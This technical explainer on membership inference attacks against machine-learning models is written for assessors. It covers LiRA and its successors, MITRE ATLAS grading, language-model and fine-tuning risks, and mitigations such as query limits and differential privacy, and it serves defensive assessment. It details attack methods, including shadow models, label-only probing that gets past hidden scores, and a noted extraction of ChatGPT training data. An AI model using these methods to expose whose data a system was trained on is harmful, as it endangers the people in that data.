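On CIFAR-10, the three attacks are within five points of each other in balanced accuracy, but LiRA finds 28 times as many members as the older shadow-model attack at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At a rate of 0.001%, it still finds 2.2% of the members on CIFAR-10 and 11.2% on CIFAR-100. A system that passed a test with an older attack may therefore fail with LiRA, so an assessor reviewing a report from before 2022 should check which attack the test used.

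In this version, the attacker has to know the candidates before training the shadow models. One set can serve all 10,000 applicants if each applicant's record goes into half of the models, but new applicants require new models. Carlini and colleagues also describe an offline version, which uses only models trained without the candidate and checks whether the target's score is surprisingly high by comparison. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found at most a fifth fewer members than the full attack with the same number of shadow models. Training many shadow models is practical when the models are small. Each CIFAR model took about six minutes to train, so training 256 of them one after another takes roughly 26 hours. If the target model takes weeks to train, most assessors could not train 256 copies.

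### Stronger and cheaper successors

Researchers still measure new attacks against LiRA, according to *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026). The strongest successors are probably those in *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025). LiRA tests each candidate separately, but whether one record was in the training data affects how the model scores others. The cascading attack therefore runs LiRA once, picks the candidates whose status looks almost certain, and trains new shadow models that include the apparent members and exclude the apparent non-members. It repeats this for up to ten rounds.

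On CIFAR-100, the cascade raised LiRA's true-positive rate from 37.6% to 45.4% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and from 23.2% to 36.7% at 0.001%. The gain on CIFAR-10 at 0.1% was small, from 8.5% to 9.7%. Computing time for CIFAR-100 on eight high-end graphics processors rose from about 10 hours to 71. The cascade therefore makes more sense for an auditor who wants the worst case for a sensitive dataset than for a routine check.

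Their proxy attack is for attackers who can't train new models for each candidate. It estimates the missing "in" curve from the scores of similar records that the shadow models were trained on. On CIFAR-100 it found 11.5% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, against 8.6% for offline LiRA, in almost the same computing time. These figures are lower than the cascade's because the attacker knows less. The proxy attack performed worse when the attacker's data came from a different source than the target's.

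Assessors who can train only a few shadow models should choose an attack other than LiRA. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership* (2026) cites evidence that LiRA is close to random guessing with two shadow models, while another attack, RMIA, works with one to four. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) explains that RMIA compares the candidate with many records from the general population, so it needs fewer models to estimate a normal score. Brännvall (2026), in *Exponential-Family Membership Inference*, showed that LiRA and RMIA are versions of the same calculation, with LiRA estimating more quantities for each record. In tests on 12 combinations of dataset and model, simpler versions outperformed LiRA until the number of shadow models reached around 32 to 64. A negative result from LiRA with ten shadow models is therefore weak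 evidence that a system is safe.

MITRE's link to replication does make sense for the attack in *GLiRA* (Galichin, Pautov and colleagues, 2024), which trains shadow models to copy the target's scores, then runs offline LiRA with them. This helps an attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture. In one such test on CIFAR-100, copying raised the true-positive rate from 6.6% to 14.7% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. *GLiRA* uses only shadow models that had not trained on the candidate, because Galichin and colleagues suspected that a copy would miss subtle differences in how the target treats members and non-members. An assessor can cite AML.T0005.001 for this attack and for Li and Zhang's, and AML.T0005.000 for ordinary shadow models.

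### How the results hold up outside the laboratory

Most published tests set the threshold using the target's own members and non-members. An internal auditor can do this, but the insurer can't, because it would already need to know which records are members. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) set the threshold on shadow models instead and assumed that 10% or 1% of candidates were members. They gave the attacker 256 shadow models and data from the same source as the target's.

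In one test they attacked CIFAR-10 models trained with standard measures against overfitting, aiming for a false-positive rate of 0.001%. The actual rate averaged 0.033% and varied widely between targets. Precision averaged 91% when 10% of candidates were members and 67% when 1% were, compared with 100% when they set the threshold on the target's own data. Even 67% precision is high enough to worry a patient. But an attack this strict finds only about one in 400 members on these models, so it would most likely find none of the 100 members in the insurer's pool.

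Jebreel and Sánchez also suggest dividing the model's average loss on new data by its average loss on training data, a quick check that needs no attack. Their most overfitted CIFAR-10 model seemed fine judged by accuracy, at 99.9% on training data and 93.6% on new data, but its loss was 71 times higher on new data. LiRA found 10.3% of that model's members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 0.3% for a traffic-sign model with a loss ratio of 1.4. Because the ratio is an average, it can't show that any particular person's data is safe, but a high value is a good reason to run the full test.

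Repeating the whole procedure with new random seeds also considerably changed which records LiRA flagged at very low false-positive rates. Ranking records by the strength of the evidence for membership was more stable, though the very top of the ranking still shifted. An auditor who wants to tell a hospital which patients are most exposed should therefore repeat the test several times and look for the records that keep appearing near the top.

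## Setting the priority and choosing mitigations

Few security teams have time to test for every technique in ATLAS, so they need a way to rank this one. MITRE gives each technique one of three maturity grades. "Feasible" means that researchers have shown that the technique works in a research setting. "Demonstrated" means that researchers or a red team have shown it on a realistic AI system. "Realized" means that a real attacker has used it. Infer Training Data Membership is Feasible, the lowest grade, while its parent, Exfiltration via AI Inference API, is Realized.

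Cunningham and Dotter describe a new maturity filter for the ATLAS matrix, meant to help users "better prioritize emerging versus mature threats". A team that looks only at Realized techniques may keep the parent but miss this sub-technique. Reading only the parent's grade could also lead a team to report wrongly that attackers are known to use membership inference.

### What the grade measures

The parent is probably graded Realized because of its sub-technique Extract AI Model, which has the same grade. In the case study for that sub-technique, MITRE records that the AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax sent over 16 million queries to Anthropic's model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and trained their own models on the answers. This did not involve membership inference.

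The July 2026 file contains 68 case studies, numbered CS0000 to CS0067. CS0000 to CS0060 and CS0067 have no link to AML.T0024.000. The other six concern prompt injection, a covert channel for malware, poisoned chat templates and hijacked model names. An assessor can repeat this check on a later release by searching the file's relationships for AML.T0024.000.

The grade seems to depend more on whether a case study exists than on how hard the technique is. MITRE also grades Journals and Conference Proceedings as Feasible, although attackers can easily read conference papers. It grades Pre-Print Repositories, a very similar technique, as Demonstrated, apparently because a team at Palo Alto Networks found a useful paper in such a repository and MITRE wrote a case study about it.

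Incidents of membership inference are also unlikely to become public. The hospital is unlikely to notice a clinic account that asks ordinary questions, and the insurer has no reason to publish what it did. The lack of recorded incidents is therefore only weak evidence that the attack is rare, but there is also no recorded incident to support a claim that it is common.

There is a fair case for raising the grade to Demonstrated. Shokri and colleagues attacked models on live Google and Amazon services, using the access any customer has. The main objection is that they had trained those models themselves on research datasets, so no company's private data was at risk. But MITRE accepts similar exercises as case studies. For example, the Palo Alto Networks team attacked a malware-traffic detector it had built to resemble its own product. By that standard, the Google and Amazon experiments would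 probably qualify.

CTID's 2024 post offers another candidate. Researchers spent $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered over 10,000 examples of its training data, some of which contained personally identifiable information. According to CTID, they then used membership inference to separate text ChatGPT had memorized from text it had invented. This is a realistic use of the technique, because an attacker who extracts a phone number from a chatbot wants to know whether it is real.

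However, the example supports this entry less than it appears to. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) describe the attack in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They reached the figure of 10,000 by finding the extracted text word for word in a large collection of web data, which requires no inference from the model's behaviour. They also obtained the personal information through extraction rather than membership inference. The example does show that membership inference can be one step in a larger attack on a live product, which a team might overlook if it judged the entry in isolation.

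The facts of the system are a better basis for priority than the grade. The hospital should rank the attack high because membership reveals a diagnosis and outsiders already hold the records they would want to test. A retailer that trained its model on daily sales totals could reasonably rank record membership near the bottom, though it might still worry about property inference.

### Why language models need a separate judgement

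MITRE's single grade covers predictive, generative and agentic AI, but the evidence is more mixed for large language models than for small classifiers. Most attacks on language models use the loss per token, which is low when the model predicts a text well. As with photographs, some texts are easy to predict whether or not the model trained on them.

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri et al., 2024) tested five such attacks on the Pythia models, which have between 160 million and 12 billion parameters. These models suit the test because their training text is public and comes with a held-out portion they never trained on. In most settings, the attacks barely beat random guessing, with an AUC below 0.6.

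Duan and colleagues give two reasons. The models train on an enormous amount of text and see most of it only about once, so a single document has little effect on them. Members and non-members also overlap, since a held-out news article may share quotations and whole sentences with articles in the training data. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) also cites the scale of the data and this overlap. The attacks seemed to work when the non-members were more recent than the members, which Duan and colleagues attribute to the difference in dates.

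None of the five attacks trained shadow models, so the poor results might have reflected weak attacks. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025) by running LiRA against models of up to one billion parameters, with shadow models trained on more than 20 billion tokens of web text. LiRA clearly beat random guessing, so pretrained models do leak membership information. But its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings, and few outsiders could afford to repeat the attack on a much larger commercial model. An assessor who gets a near-chance result on a pretrained model using an attack without shadow models has learned little about how a stronger attack would perform.

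Fine-tuning, in which an owner trains an existing model further on their own data, deserves more concern. *Pop Quiz Attack* cites earlier work showing that fine-tuning can increase privacy risks. The fine-tuning dataset is usually much smaller than the original training set, and the model often trains on it several times. If the original model is public, the attacker also has an example of a model that never trained on the owner's data.

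Suppose a law firm fine-tunes a public model on 5,000 client letters. On similar letters the firm left out of the fine-tuning data, the loss per token falls from 2.6 in the public model to 2.3 in the fine-tuned one, because the model has learned the firm's style. On one letter, it falls from 2.6 to 1.7. The extra drop suggests this letter was in the fine-tuning data.

A long letter may contain only one distinctive passage, such as a name beside a case number, and an average over the whole letter can hide that passage. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) presents attacks that examine stretches of text, and reports their true-positive rates at fixed false-positive rates, including 1%.

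Attacks that compare losses require token probabilities. Other attacks need only a model's text output, but according to *Pop Quiz Attack* they have had "varying degrees of success". With an agent, the assessor should also check where a leaked document came from. If the agent retrieved the client's letter from a connected database, the leak is not evidence about the training data and belongs under a different ATLAS entry.

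### Hiding or blurring the scores

MITRE links four mitigations to AML.T0024.000:

| Mitigation | MITRE's advice for this entry | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Output obfuscation (AML.M0002) | Show fewer results, coarser classes or less precise numbers; use randomized smoothing | Some attacks need only the label |
| Query limits (AML.M0004) | Limit API queries in a given period | Some attacks need one query per record |
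| AI Telemetry Logging (AML.M0024) | Use logs to help identify stolen data | The queries can look ordinary |
| AI Red Team (AML.M0035) | Test whether outputs reveal the membership of known training samples | Finds a leak but doesn't close it |

MITRE repeats its advice on output obfuscation word for word for model inversion, model extraction and two Discovery techniques, so an assessor has to work out what each measure does against membership inference.

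Reducing the precision of the scores does little to protect the people most at risk. The applicant with unusual blood results typically scored about 98% in models trained on her record and 73% in models trained without it. Rounded to the nearest ten percent, these scores become 100% and 70%, still easy to tell apart. For the typical patient, rounding removes the gap between 98.2% and 98.0%, but that gap was already almost no evidence of membership.

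Showing only the top result has a similar limit, because LiRA uses only the score for the correct answer, which is often the top one. Randomized smoothing combines the model's answers to many noisy copies of an input. This blurs small differences, but if each query uses new noise, an attacker can repeat the query and average much of the noise away.

Coarser classes look more promising, because the precision of Shokri and colleagues' attack fell sharply when they sorted purchases into two classes instead of 100. But they trained the model on two classes. An owner who trains on 100 and merges the labels only at the API changes what the attacker sees but not the model itself.

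The owner could go further and return only the predicted label, without scores. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) shows why this isn't enough. It tends to take a larger change to the input to flip the label for a record the model trained on. The insurer could submit an applicant's record many times, slightly altering the age or a blood result each time, and count how often the predicted length of treatment changes.

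In their tests, label-only attacks did about as well as attacks that used the scores, and they got past defences that disguised the scores. Only differentially private training and strong L2 regularization, a penalty that keeps weights small, stopped every attack. These results, like Li and Zhang's label-only results, are mostly averages, but they are still good reason to reject a report that treats hiding the scores as a complete fix.

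### Limiting and watching the queries

Query limits restrict how many people an attacker can test, but they don't make the result for each person less accurate. Under the hospital's cap of 10,000 queries a month, an insurer that has trained its shadow models elsewhere can run LiRA on 10,000 applicants. MITRE acknowledges in its general description of the mitigation that limits may not stop attacks "that require few requests or are performed against an offline model", but it leaves this out of its advice for this entry.

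Limits are more useful when the owner also hides the scores, so assessing the two measures separately would understate their combined value. If a label-only attack needs 100 altered copies of each record, the same cap allows the insurer to test only 100 applicants a month.

Any per-account limit also depends on knowing who holds the accounts. The companies in the Claude case averaged about 670 queries per fraudulent account, too few to reach the hospital's monthly cap. MITRE's mitigation for this problem, Control Access to AI Models and Data in Production (AML.M0019), calls for identity checks, authentication and monitoring. But within this family MITRE links it only to the parent technique, so an assessor who works from the sub-technique's list alone will miss it.

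Logging works best against attacks that need unusual queries. Hundreds of near-identical patient records from one clinic should stand out, as should the millions of queries needed to build synthetic training data. LiRA's single query per applicant looks like normal use. MITRE writes that logs can help identify whether sensitive data has been exfiltrated, but in this case they can show only which applicants the insurer asked about, not what it concluded about them.

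That record could still matter later, for instance if an applicant complains that the insurer turned her away. To be useful, it has to include the account, the input and the output, so the hospital must protect a new store of medical data.

AI Red Team, created on 21 July 2026, is the newest of the four mitigations and the only one that has the owner measure the leak. MITRE's general instructions are sound: define the attacker's access and knowledge, set success criteria before starting, run privacy-invasive tests in an isolated environment, and retest after making changes. The advice for this entry is less complete, because it mentions "known training samples" but not the known non-members a tester needs to calculate a false-positive rate. It also covers only record membership, so a team that follows it exactly won't test for the "global characteristics" in the entry's first sentence.

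### Training with differential privacy

Output obfuscation, query limits and logging all act on the API, so they no longer help if an attacker gets the weights. Protection in that case has to come from training. None of the mitigations MITRE links to this entry is specifically about training, and the closest is AI Red Team, whose advice mentions "privacy-preserving training".

The best-understood method is differential privacy. A training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

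Pr(model falls in S, with the record) ≤ e^ε × Pr(model falls in S, without it) + δ

To apply this to membership inference, let S be all the models for which an attack would answer "member". The probability on the left is then the attack's true-positive rate for that record, and the probability on the right is its false-positive rate:

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

The bound holds for every attack, including one by someone who has the weights and knows every other training record. Its strength depends on ε. The table below assumes δ is small enough to ignore. The last column applies the bound to the insurer's pool, in which 1% of applicants are members.

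| ε | Highest possible TPR at 0.1% FPR | Highest possible chance that a flagged applicant is a member |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 36% |
| 8 | almost 100% | 97% |

The insurer learns very little from a positive result at ε = 1. At ε = 8, the formula gives a useless limit of 298%, and a companion bound lowers it only to 99.97%. If a report describes a model as using differential privacy but doesn't give ε, readers can't tell whether the guarantee is meaningful.

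The unit of protection matters as much. If ε = 1 applies to each record, a patient with twelve records has a guarantee of only ε = 12, which is no practical limit. The hospital would need to treat all of a patient's records as one unit during training.

Differentially private training lowers accuracy because the usual method limits each record's influence on the weights and adds random noise. De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, reached 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 using no other data, while ordinary training commonly exceeds 95%. The loss in accuracy was much smaller when they started from a model pretrained on other images. On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, they reached 86.7% at ε = 8, about four points below the best ordinary result at the time, and 83.8% at ε = 0.5. The privacy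 guarantee in that case covers only the ImageNet pictures, not the pretraining data, so this approach suits an owner whose pretraining data isn't sensitive.

Differential privacy still lowers the performance of language models considerably. Google says VaultGemma (2025), a one-billion-parameter model trained with differential privacy, performs comparably to models trained without it about five years earlier. Its guarantee of ε ≤ 2 applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, so a person whose details appear in many sequences gets weaker protection.

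Some owners will accept a large ε to keep the model accurate, which can be reasonable. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that differentially private training stopped their attacks even when ε was too large to give a meaningful guarantee. In that case, the only evidence of protection comes from the attacks people have tried, so the owner should test the model with LiRA and report the result alongside ε, δ and the unit of protection.
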